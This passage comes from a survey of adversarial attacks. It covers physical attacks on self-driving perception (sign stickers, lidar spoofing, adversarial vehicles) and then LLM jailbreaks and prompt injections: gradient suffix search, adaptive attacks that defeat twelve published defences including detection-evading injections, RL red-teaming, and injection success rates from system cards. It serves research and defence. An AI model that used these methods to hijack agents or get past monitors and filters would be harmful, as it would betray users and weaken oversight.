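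The same arithmetic helps an attacker who uses a fake sign. If the detector detects it as real in only 1% of frames, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 frames is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so real frames are not independent. If the frames in which the stickers fail are clustered, the stickers may hide the sign through an entire approach much more often than 37% of the time. The outcome also depends on how the car handles a single detection, because the attacker gets another chance only if the car discards the sign as soon as it stops detecting it.

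### Commercial cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that production cars often keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view. They parked a car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four models tested responded in every trial as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an unseen object within about three seconds. These cars store the sign's type and position and clear them only after passing that position, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. This is useful in driving because a car must still stop at a stop sign after a lorry briefly blocks its view of the sign.

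Wang and colleagues also tested whether published attacks could hide signs from the same four cars. The cars came from a list of five recent models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They don't reveal which four they used or which car was which. They reproduced RP₂ and two later attacks, *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), building each against two research detectors as surrogate models. They then drove each car towards the altered signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

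| Car | Sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Remembers the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported on other research models. Only RP₂ and *Seeing isn't Believing* worked. They were built on different surrogates, and each hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* had reported a success against an unnamed commercial vehicle, but its attack failed in every test here.

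Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason for the low success rate. Their results across cars give this little support, because the car that did not keep signs in memory resisted every attack, and the only car the attacks fooled was one that did. With so few cars, other differences between the detectors could easily outweigh the effect of memory.

The slow speed also made hiding the sign harder. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with under four seconds at 30 mph, so it has many more chances to detect the sign. This makes the two successes more impressive, but some of the failed attacks might have succeeded at normal speed. Three runs per test also leave room for chance, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight.

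The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. But that figure counts all sales by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

### Why faking is easier than hiding

To study memory without buying more cars, Wang and colleagues built it into a formula. They divide the approach, of length d, into n equal stretches and measure the success rate fᵢ of the attack in each. If the car moves at speed v and needs a time τ to memorise a sign, the approach contains d/(vτ) chances to memorise it. A hiding attack has to succeed at all of them:

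hiding = ∏ fᵢ^(d/(nvτ))

A faking attack needs only one:

faking = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvτ))

Hiding an object from the vehicle requires the attack to succeed in every stretch of road, while faking one requires only a single success. If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each of five stretches, hiding works 3% of the time and faking 97%. Wang and colleagues prove that hiding is never easier than faking when both have the same success rate in each stretch.

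RP₂'s average success rate is a misleading measure of its effect on a moving car. Against the model it was built for, its success rates in six 5 m stretches, from nearest to farthest, were 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100%, an average of 56.8%. But a car at 30 mph that takes a full second to memorise a sign would miss it in only about 15% of approaches, and one that takes half a second would miss it in about 2%. The average miss rate over common speeds and memory times is 6.6%. The high success rates beyond 20 m make almost no difference because the sign becomes visible again before the car reaches it.

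| Hiding attack | Known model: average per frame | Known model: whole approach | Other models: average per frame | Other models: whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Two of the attacks appear to work better over a vehicle's whole approach against other models than against the one they were designed for. The figures for other models are averages over six detectors, so one detector that the stickers fool at every distance can raise the average a lot.

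*Seeing isn't Believing* also gives a method for making a fake sign. Against the known model, the fake sign worked in individual frames only about a third as often as the hiding attack. Over a whole approach, it worked 87.6% of the time against the known model and 64.2% against the others. Measuring success over a whole approach also changes which improvements matter to an attacker. A design meant to make fake signs work over a wider range of distances raised RP₂'s average success per frame by about 22 percentage points, but raised its success over a whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

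Like the 100-frame example, the formula treats separate chances as independent, so it probably overstates how hard it is to hide a sign and how easy it is to fake one. Wang and colleagues showed that a car will remember a genuine sign after seeing it for a second. This is good but indirect evidence that it would remember a convincing fake, because they did not show their four cars fake signs designed by these attacks.

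Other researchers have fooled production cars with fakes that required no optimisation. EV Design & Manufacturing's *low tech chaos* describes how Israeli researchers projected speed-limit signs onto trees, which made some vehicles accelerate, and images of people onto the road, which made some brake suddenly. The detectors were arguably right, since a projected speed-limit sign looks like a real one, but the cars had no adequate way to check whether the image belonged to a real object.

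Because the vehicle remembers signs it has detected, a defence against hiding only has to let it detect the sign once during the approach, while a defence against fakes has to reject them every time.

### Steering a car out of its lane

The same researchers projected lane markings onto the ground of an empty car park, and a Tesla on Autopilot veered into what would have been the oncoming lane. Lane-keeping is an attractive target because the system has to steer by some estimate of the lane at every moment, and a small error in the estimate moves the car. A planner, by contrast, can ignore a sign that appears for a single frame.

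When a car reacts to an attack, its movement changes what its camera sees next, so an attack that works on a recorded video may not work on a moving car. A closed-loop test includes this effect. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), Sato and others used optimised patches on the road surface to attack systems that keep a car centred in its lane. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* reports that the patches could make a car leave its lane within a driver's reaction time. This is more serious than a wrong label on a dashboard, because even a driver who is watching the road may be too late to correct the steering.

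A road patch can be optimised for a narrower range of views than a sticker on a sign, because the car drives over it at a fairly predictable height and angle. However, the patch has to survive tyres and dirt, and it affects every car that uses the lane.

*Beyond the Glow* tested markers that glow in the dark. In digital experiments, the worst-affected lane detectors failed completely and even the best failed about a third of the time. Physical tests on a device with Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, confirmed the risk. However, the lane detectors' failure rates don't measure how often a car would leave its lane.

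### Hiding a car from lidar

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes, which gives the car a three-dimensional cloud of points. Stickers affect lidar much less than they affect cameras, but an attacker can fire a laser at the sensor and overwrite the real echoes. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) tested blind versions of this attack by replaying false points to the perception software of Baidu's Apollo driving system in several ways. None made the software detect an obstacle, because a real car returns many more points over a much wider angle than these attacks produced.

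Hiding a real object from a lidar takes less precision than faking one. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated such an attack against moving vehicles. Earlier physical attacks had worked only up to 15 m away and on cars moving at 5 km/h or less. The new system stands at the roadside and finds the lidar with an infrared camera, where the sensor's laser shows up brightly even from 100 m away. A motor keeps the attacking laser pointed at the lidar. The laser fires so rapidly that its false pulses drown out the echoes from objects in that direction, and the attacker doesn't need to know where the lidar is scanning.

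Some newer lidars send their pulses in pairs with a varying gap and reject echoes whose gap doesn't match. An attacker who fires pulses rapidly can match the gap by chance, but firing fast enough overheats the attacker's laser. Sato and colleagues therefore made an adaptive version of the attack that rests the laser while the lidar scans elsewhere, which requires some knowledge of the lidar's timing.

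They tested both versions while a person drove the target car at up to 60 km/h past a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The table gives the results at 60 km/h and how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to the pedestrian | 20–30 m | 30–40 m | 40–50 m | 50–60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar without paired pulses: detected, no attack | 100% | 100% | 89% | 94% |
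| Lidar without paired pulses: attack success | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lidar with paired pulses: detected, no attack | 49% | 53% | 70% | 100% |
| Lidar with paired pulses: adaptive attack success | 50% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

The braking distance at 60 km/h is about 20 m, so a car that first detects a pedestrian 20 m away has to brake instantly. This makes the result for the first lidar alarming. The adaptive attack is less convincing at close range, because it succeeded half the time at 20 to 30 m, but the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without the attack.

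These runs measured the detector's output while a driver controlled the vehicle. For a closed-loop test, Sato and colleagues used a small research vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, it stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock-up of an SUV. With the laser on, it drove into the mock-up at up to 5 km/h. In another test, at 15 km/h, the attackers added a ghost wall, and the vehicle stopped in front of it until the attack ended. The ghost wall required an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern, and many newer lidars vary their timing.

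The software in the crash test found obstacles by grouping neighbouring points into clusters, without a neural network, and the attack removed the points. The attack therefore didn't need a weakness in a learned model, and better training wouldn't have helped. Sato and colleagues recommend stronger randomisation in the lidar, a check for the scattered points that the attack leaves behind, and slowing down when such points appear. Cameras and radar could also help, but they have their own vulnerabilities, and the researchers consider combining sensors far from a sufficient defence.

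### Attacks from another car

An attacker using the laser has to wait for a car to pass, while one who drives alongside the victim can choose when to attack and see how the car responds.

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) proposes painting the attacker's car with a fixed pattern that looks different from different angles. As the two cars move, the victim's detector places the painted car's bounding box slightly wrong, and the error changes with the angle. Tracking software normally smooths out isolated errors, but a series of small, consistent errors can look like real movement. The tracking and prediction software therefore interprets the changing error as the painted car moving into the victim's lane, and the victim brakes. The attacker needs either the victim's perception model or a surrogate.

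Unlike the paint, a screen can respond to the victim. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a car drives ahead of the victim and displays patches that steer the victim along a route the attacker chose. The system, JackZebra, prepares the patches in advance. On the road it estimates the victim's position, switches to the patch needed next, and obeys traffic lights so that neither car attracts attention. In a simulator it diverted the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes (87%). Physical tests used a DonkeyCar, a small model vehicle. Each correction depends on where the victim has just gone, so the attack is interactive even though the attacker never sees the model's output.

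Other road users can also cause a crash without deceiving the sensors. An autonomous vehicle may recognise every other vehicle correctly and still plan badly when one brakes or turns across its path. Developers look for such situations in simulation because dangerous ones are rare in recorded traffic.

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-attacker*, took 485 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a robotaxi company, and turned ordinary vehicles in them into attackers. A language model writes a short program that picks the vehicles best placed to cause a collision. After each trial in the simulator, it receives the success rate and revises the program. For each chosen vehicle, a traffic-forecasting model then proposes several paths, and the attack takes the one that maximises

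P(Y_adv | X) · P(Y_ego | X) · P(C | Y_ego, Y_adv)

X is the scene so far, Y_adv is the attacker's path, Y_ego is the path of the car under test, and C is a collision. The first factor favours paths a real driver might take, much like the plausibility constraint on an altered email or program. The second is based on how the tested car drove in earlier runs, so the attack changes as the car learns. The last favours paths that lead to a crash.

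With two attackers, the method caused a collision in 90.4% of scenes when the tested car replayed its recorded path, and in 50.8% when a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning could react. With randomly chosen attackers, the rates were 39.0% and 26.9%. The 90.4% figure is a poor measure of safety because a replayed car cannot brake. The 50.8% figure also overstates the attackers' effect, because policies trained on recorded traffic crashed in 22.6% of ordinary scenes in a separate test.

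Mei and colleagues then added the generated scenes to the training data. They tested the resulting policies on 100 scenes kept out of training, both as recorded and with attackers added.

| Training data | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Crashes, one attacker | Crashes, two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes only | 22.6% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| With one attacker added | 13.3% | 22.8% | 29.9% |
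| With two attackers added | 8.8% | 18.0% | 23.8% |

Training against attackers more than halved crashes in ordinary traffic without reducing how much of the route the car completed. This is the strongest part of the result because nobody designed the ordinary scenes to resemble the training attacks. The other two columns are less informative about new threats because the same generator produced the training and test attacks. A real attacker would also lack the simulator's exact data on every vehicle's position, and would have to crash a real car.

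### Few trials on a real road

Lack of access to vehicle software limits road attacks more than the mathematics does. Manufacturers keep their perception software closed, and Wang and colleagues know of no general way to reverse-engineer it. They therefore had to build every attack on research models, without knowing whether it would work on the cars they borrowed or rented. The vehicle that Sato and colleagues crashed ran open-source software on a development platform, so its crash doesn't show how a commercial robotaxi would react.

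Attackers can get more feedback than one might expect from closed software. Someone in the car can read the recognised sign on the dashboard, and someone outside can at least watch the car brake or swerve. An attacker could also rent the same model of car as the victim's and test in private, as a well-funded network attacker might buy the victim's intrusion detector. But the dashboard shows the recognised sign without a confidence score, and it shows speed limits only after the car has passed the sign.

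Each test is also slow. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each, or about three minutes per run. They ruled out even 30 runs per sign because the tests would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed during that time. Estimating a single gradient for a model with 1,000 features takes 1,001 queries, which would last about 50 hours at three minutes each, even if the car returned scores. A screen like JackZebra's would save the time spent changing posters, but the car would still have to drive up to the sign again for every query.

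## How are large language models attacked through text?

The user of a large language model can try a new attack every few seconds, faster than someone can test an altered road sign. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Many products also run the model as an agent, which can call tools to open web pages, edit files or send emails, so text can now trigger actions.

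### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and the user's agent follows them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether the attacker works against the developer's intentions, as in a jailbreak, or the user's, as in an injection. Jailbreaks mostly threaten the public, while injections harm particular people, for instance when an agent leaks its user's private data or deletes their files.

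Jailbreaks and prompt injections also call for different defences. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that a model can stop a jailbreak by refusing, but an agent that stops work whenever it meets an injection leaves its user's task unfinished. The email that contains the planted instruction may also contain the meeting time the user asked for, so the agent has to use one part and ignore the other.

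### What each attacker can change

The problem space for a jailbreak is anything the user can type. Altered malware or spam must still do its original job, but a jailbreak only has to produce the answer the user wants. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* why researchers can't easily limit which prompts an attacker may use. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers cap the size of the change, because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog wouldn't reveal a flaw in the classifier. Such a cap makes no sense for a language model that shouldn't produce harmful text in response to any prompt.

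A person who plants an injection has less control, because the text goes through several steps before the model reads it.

| Step | What happens to the planted text | What the attacker does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The agent opens the page, or a search tool finds it | Whether the agent ever reads it |
| Conversion | Software turns the page or file into plain text | Which comments, hidden parts and formatting survive |
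| Cutting | The product keeps some passages and drops others | Where the cuts fall |
| Assembly | The product adds the text to its own instructions and the user's request, often between markers | The instructions, the request and the markers |
| Tokenisation | A program splits everything into short pieces | The rules for splitting |
| Reply | The model writes an answer or calls a tool | The model, its random choices and any filters |

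Converting a page to text and cutting it discards information, so nobody can recover the original page from what the model reads. But a sentence that remains after these steps usually reaches the model unchanged, unlike a pattern on a road sign.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections also give the attacker different feedback. Someone attempting a jailbreak sees the whole reply, though often not the token probabilities. Someone who plants an injection in a stranger's inbox sees nothing unless the agent does something visible to them, such as sending them an email. Like a spammer, they can still practise on their own account if the product is open to anyone.

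### From text to tokens

A program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 100,000 entries. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector, and computes everything else from these vectors. Tokenisation is therefore the first step of the feature mapping φ.

An attacker can nearly reverse tokenisation by joining the tokens into text, but the text may not split into the same tokens again. Suppose the vocabulary contains "play", "ing" and "playing". A search might find that the token "play" followed by the token "ing" has the desired effect. When the attacker types the word, the tokeniser produces the single token "playing", and the model receives a different input. If ψ joins tokens t into text and φ splits text into tokens, φ(ψ(t)) need not equal t. This is a mild form of the inverse feature-mapping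 problem, because the attacker can run each candidate through the tokeniser again and discard those that change.

Finding good tokens for an attack is much harder than finding good changes to an image's pixels. With white-box access, an attacker can compute how a small change to a token's embedding would affect the output, just as with a pixel's brightness. But the attacker can't make that small change in text, because the vocabulary has no token that is only slightly different from, for example, "play".

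In a simplified example, each embedding is a single number e, the attacker wants to minimize (e − 1)², and the only two tokens lie at 0 and 3. Starting from the token at 0, gradient descent moves to 1, where the value is 0. No token lies there, and rounding to the nearest one returns the original token. The token at 3 lies in the direction of the gradient step, but its value is 4, which is worse than the original token's value of 1.

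### Greedy coordinate gradient search

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient search, which uses the gradient only to suggest tokens and then tests the suggestions. The attacker adds a suffix s, typically 20 tokens long, to a forbidden request x. The search looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase y that agrees to help:

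min over s of L(s) = −log P(y | x, s)

At each step, the gradient gives an estimate of how L would change if token v replaced the token in position i:

ΔL ≈ (e_v − e_sᵢ) · ∇ᵢL

Here e_v and e_sᵢ are the embeddings of the new and old tokens, and ∇ᵢL is the gradient at that position. In the example with two tokens, the gradient at 0 is −2, so the formula predicts that switching to 3 will lower the value by 6, but the switch raises it by 3. Because the estimates can be very wrong, the algorithm picks 512 promising replacements, runs the model on each, and keeps the best.

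According to Nasr and colleagues, the search takes 500 steps of 512 evaluations, or 256,000 evaluations for one short suffix. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ suffixes of that length, so the search tests almost none of them. Rando and colleagues call such methods extremely inefficient and close to random search. The suffixes also tend to be gibberish, which makes them easy to notice. The method became influential because it automated jailbreaks and because suffixes built on one model sometimes worked on others.

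### When is an output harmful?

The search favors text that makes the model begin by agreeing to help, but the model can agree and then write something useless. Experimenters therefore need another way to decide whether a jailbreak worked. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but "harmful" has no formal definition.

Early studies decided whether an attack had succeeded by looking for certain phrases in the reply. Most now use another language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues find several faults with this. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if its content is harmless. A prompt that gets past the target's safeguards may also mislead the judge. And if a defence uses the same judge to block replies, no reply that gets through will count as harmful, so the defence gets a perfect score by definition. People aren't reliable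 judges either, since someone without expert knowledge can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. It is also unclear what counts as an attack. A user who asks the model to repeat a harmful passage gets harmful text back but learns nothing new.

Injections are easier to score because they usually aim to trigger an action. In AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, an agent works through simulated office tasks, and a program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Nasr and colleagues still found cases where the automatic check was wrong, and had people rule on appeals.

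### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with methods that could adapt to it. They distinguished three levels of access: white-box, black-box with the model's probabilities, and black-box with only its output. They assumed ample computing power at every level, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail rather than how much computation an attack would need.

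All their attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores the target's responses, selects the most promising texts, and updates the method for proposing new ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- The gradient attack was greedy coordinate gradient search.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training proposed a text, saw the response and its score, and tried again, for five rounds. It did this in 32 separate sessions per example and learned from the scores.
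- In the search attack, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time, and a second model commented on the results and scored them from 1 to 10. The search kept a varied pool of the best attempts and could send up to 800 queries per scenario.
- More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and earned more points for shorter attacks.

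Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks parts of the text with special delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful replies. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time. Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. The attacks succeeded in every test against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate was 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% with the search.

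Four defences were filters, separate models that screen text for attacks. The remaining two relied on a secret. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a hidden key and treats the input as hostile if the model doesn't. The attack got past it every time by redefining the terms of the task instead of telling the model to abandon it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked. With that information, it soon found injections that took effect only during the real run, and succeeded 95% of the time.

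The researchers tested seven of the defences on AgentDojo with several underlying models. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack uses a single template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini: ordinary tasks completed | Gemini: fixed attack | Gemini: search | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
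| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so all eight rows would have been rated perfectly secure in a static test. The search succeeded more often partly because it tried up to 800 texts per scenario, while the fixed attack used one. But the search's successful attacks on Gemini took a median of only 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence.

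The choice of model mattered at least as much as most of the defences. GPT-5 Mini with no defence resisted the search better than Gemini did with any defence except PIGuard, and PIGuard nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks Gemini completed. The headline attack success rate of over 90% against most defences therefore applies to particular pairings of defence and model. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

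They also left out defences that make the agent plan its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. An injection can't change a plan that already exists, so their attacks would have failed in most of the scenarios they chose. These defences suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

### Why do rewriting and people beat gradients?

Nasr et al. and Rando et al. agree that people still find stronger attacks on language models than optimisation does. Against image models, by contrast, gradient methods that used little compute found attacks that no person could have drawn.

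One reason is that greedy coordinate gradient search replaces one token at a time, and most replacements in a sensible sentence produce nonsense. A person or a language model can change the whole approach at once, for example by presenting the injected action as something the agent must do before it can finish the user's task. Malware authors benefit similarly from pasting in working code instead of altering single bytes. Fluent text is also harder for a filter to detect, since many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office notices.

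Another reason to rewrite text is that the attacker needs only the target's responses, whereas computing a gradient requires the target's parameters. Even the parameters aren't enough against an agent because, as He et al. note, an agent alternates between writing text and calling tools, and the attacker can't compute a gradient through a tool call.

There is less direct evidence against gradient attacks than these arguments suggest. Nasr and colleagues used the gradient attack on only one defence, RPO, where it succeeded almost as often as reinforcement learning (96% against 98%). The case against gradients rests mainly on the computation they require and the many targets they can't be used on.

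In 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this comparison treats hundreds of contestants as a single attacker and counts only one run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

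### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Human testers are expensive, so developers also train language models to attack other models and use the successful prompts as training data for the defence. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, describe the usual method. An attacker model writes a prompt, a victim model replies, and a classifier estimates the probability r that the reply is harmful. Training adjusts the attacker to maximise

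E[r] − β · D(attacker, reference)

where D measures how far the attacker's prompts have drifted from those of an ordinary language model, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

An attacker trained this way tends to find one kind of prompt that works and repeat it. In an example from an earlier method, three prompts in a row were versions of a request to find out where someone lives. Yun and colleagues prevent this by regularly training the victim model to refuse the prompts found so far, which removes the reward for repeating them, and restarting the attacker from scratch. Five rounds covered most of the variety the method could find, and the retraining added 78 minutes to about 22.5 hours of computing.

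Yun and colleagues then trained one victim model on prompts from the new method and another on prompts from the best earlier method, and attacked each with the method it had not been trained on. The new attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time and the old ones 0.07%. They describe this as an improvement of more than 400 times, but the two rates come from different victims, so the ratio reflects both stronger attacks and better defensive training.

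The victims were small, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a classifier labelled what was harmful. Some of the prompts weren't disguised. One asks whether it is wrong to dislike someone of a different race, which a good model should answer rather than refuse. A victim that refused everything would have a perfect defence rate. The retrained victim did about as well as before on six general benchmarks, but those test subjects like science and arithmetic, so they wouldn't show whether it now refuses reasonable questions about sensitive topics.

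### Training agents to ignore injections

He and colleagues found the same repetition in attackers trained to write injections, and concluded that it weakens defences trained on their attacks. One attacker, PISmith, succeeded against a small model from the Qwen family on 68.75% of the training tasks, while another, RL-Hammer, succeeded on 33.39%. Yet after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the strongest of three new attacks succeeded against the model 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. In three of four such comparisons, training on the more successful attacker's attacks left the model more vulnerable. They attribute this to attackers that reword a few strategies over and over, but acknowledge that they haven't ruled out other causes.

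Their own method, PIPETTE, rewards new strategies. A language model describes how each successful injection redirected the agent, and an algorithm reduces these descriptions to a dictionary of recurring strategies. Each new injection then gets an explainability score, ES, between 0 and 1, for how fully the dictionary accounts for it. On top of the reward for success, the attacker earns

r = success × (1 − ES)

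where success is 1 or 0. An injection that works by a familiar trick, with an ES of 0.9, earns an extra 0.1, and one that works in a mostly new way, with an ES of 0.2, earns 0.8.

The second stage trains the agent on the collected injections. The agent learns to check, before acting, whether the material it has just read contains instructions and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. The training also scores every token the agent writes by comparing how likely it would be if the agent had been told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if the agent had been told to obey it. Unlike a single score for the whole task, these scores show which words led the agent to follow the injection.

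He and colleagues tested the trained agents on 40 pairs of user and injected tasks from AgentDojo, which they hadn't used in training. They used two attacks, each with about 250 attempts per pair. One is a tree search that branches out from promising texts and drops weak ones. The other is a genetic search based on the one Nasr and colleagues used.

| Model | Defence | Tree search | Genetic search |
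|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen, 27 billion | None | 40% | 70% |
| | SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | The developer's own training | 50% | 92.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

The agents kept almost all of their usefulness. Without an attack, the Qwen model completed 93.8% of user tasks before the training and 92.8% after. During the genetic search, it completed 97.5% before and 90% after. CaMeL, a defence that plans tool calls in advance, reduced usefulness more. When He and colleagues tested it on a smaller Qwen model with fixed attacks, CaMeL let through only 1.7% of the attacks, but the agent completed 37% of its tasks under attack, compared with 58% with PIPETTE.

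These low success rates came from a weak attacker. The model that rewrote the injections had only 4 billion parameters and no information about how the defence worked. A stronger attacker can do much better. Nasr and colleagues beat MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the attacks and a median of 37 queries, while the genetic search here beat it 12.5% of the time with several times as many attempts available. The two studies used versions of different sizes, and the small Llama model was hard to hijack even without a defence, so the attacker doesn't explain the whole gap. With only 40 task pairs, even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. He and colleagues say that a larger budget may succeed more often.

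### How well do deployed models resist?

Developers have begun to publish how often injections succeed within a given number of attempts. Most of these figures appear in system cards, the testing reports released with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, uses a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. The benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks that people devised in a contest, chosen because they worked on several models.

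The table adds two older results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers an earlier Gray Swan test, and VentureBeat reports figures for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The last column shows the rate expected if the attempts were independent, calculated as for a fake road sign filmed in many frames.

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | If attempts were independent |
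|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The measured rates are lower because nearly every attack fails in some scenarios, while attacks succeed quickly in others. A persistent attacker therefore succeeds less often than one would predict from the single-attempt rate, but still far more often than a single test would show.

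Opus 5 did much better than other developers' models on the 2026 benchmark. Attacks on the best of those models, Meta's Muse Spark, succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and the attacks were fixed in advance, so they could not adapt to Opus 5.

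Anthropic also reports a test in which an adaptive attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 13 scenarios. Adding probes that inspect incoming text for injections reduced that to 4 scenarios. Against Opus 4.8 without its reasoning mode, the attacker succeeded in 38 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a permissive test, because real attackers don't know the scenario in advance and risk detection with each attempt. In one respect it was less demanding than the tests by Nasr and colleagues, because the attacker, Gray Swan's tool, had learned its attacks on earlier models before using them on Opus 5.

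How often attacks succeed depends heavily on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but attacks on the screen-operating agent built on the same model usually succeeded eventually. For agents that use a web browser, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 31.5% for Opus 4.8 before safeguards, also across 129 browser environments.

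These browser figures don't form a simple trend. Anthropic earlier reported 8.0% for the older Opus 4.5 without safeguards, and 1.4% with them, against an attacker that combined known techniques. The later test used an attacker that adapted to the model's responses, so Opus 4.8 wasn't necessarily weaker than the older model. OpenAI's published score for GPT-5.5, 0.963 out of 1, is even harder to compare because it measures resistance to known attacks in one setting, and VentureBeat notes that OpenAI disclosed nothing else about it.

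All these numbers concern injections. For harmful requests from users, Anthropic reports that Opus 5, without extra safeguards, refused 89% of the time on a set of 61 prohibited coding tasks. This doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, because nobody reworded the refused requests and tried again.

A low success rate can still matter when one text reaches many agents. Anthropic points out that a single injection on a public web page can affect any agent that reads it, without the attacker choosing a victim. If 10,000 agents read the page and each had a 0.2% chance of obeying, about 20 would obey, and the attacker would need no feedback from any of them.

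## Does an attack built on one model work on another?

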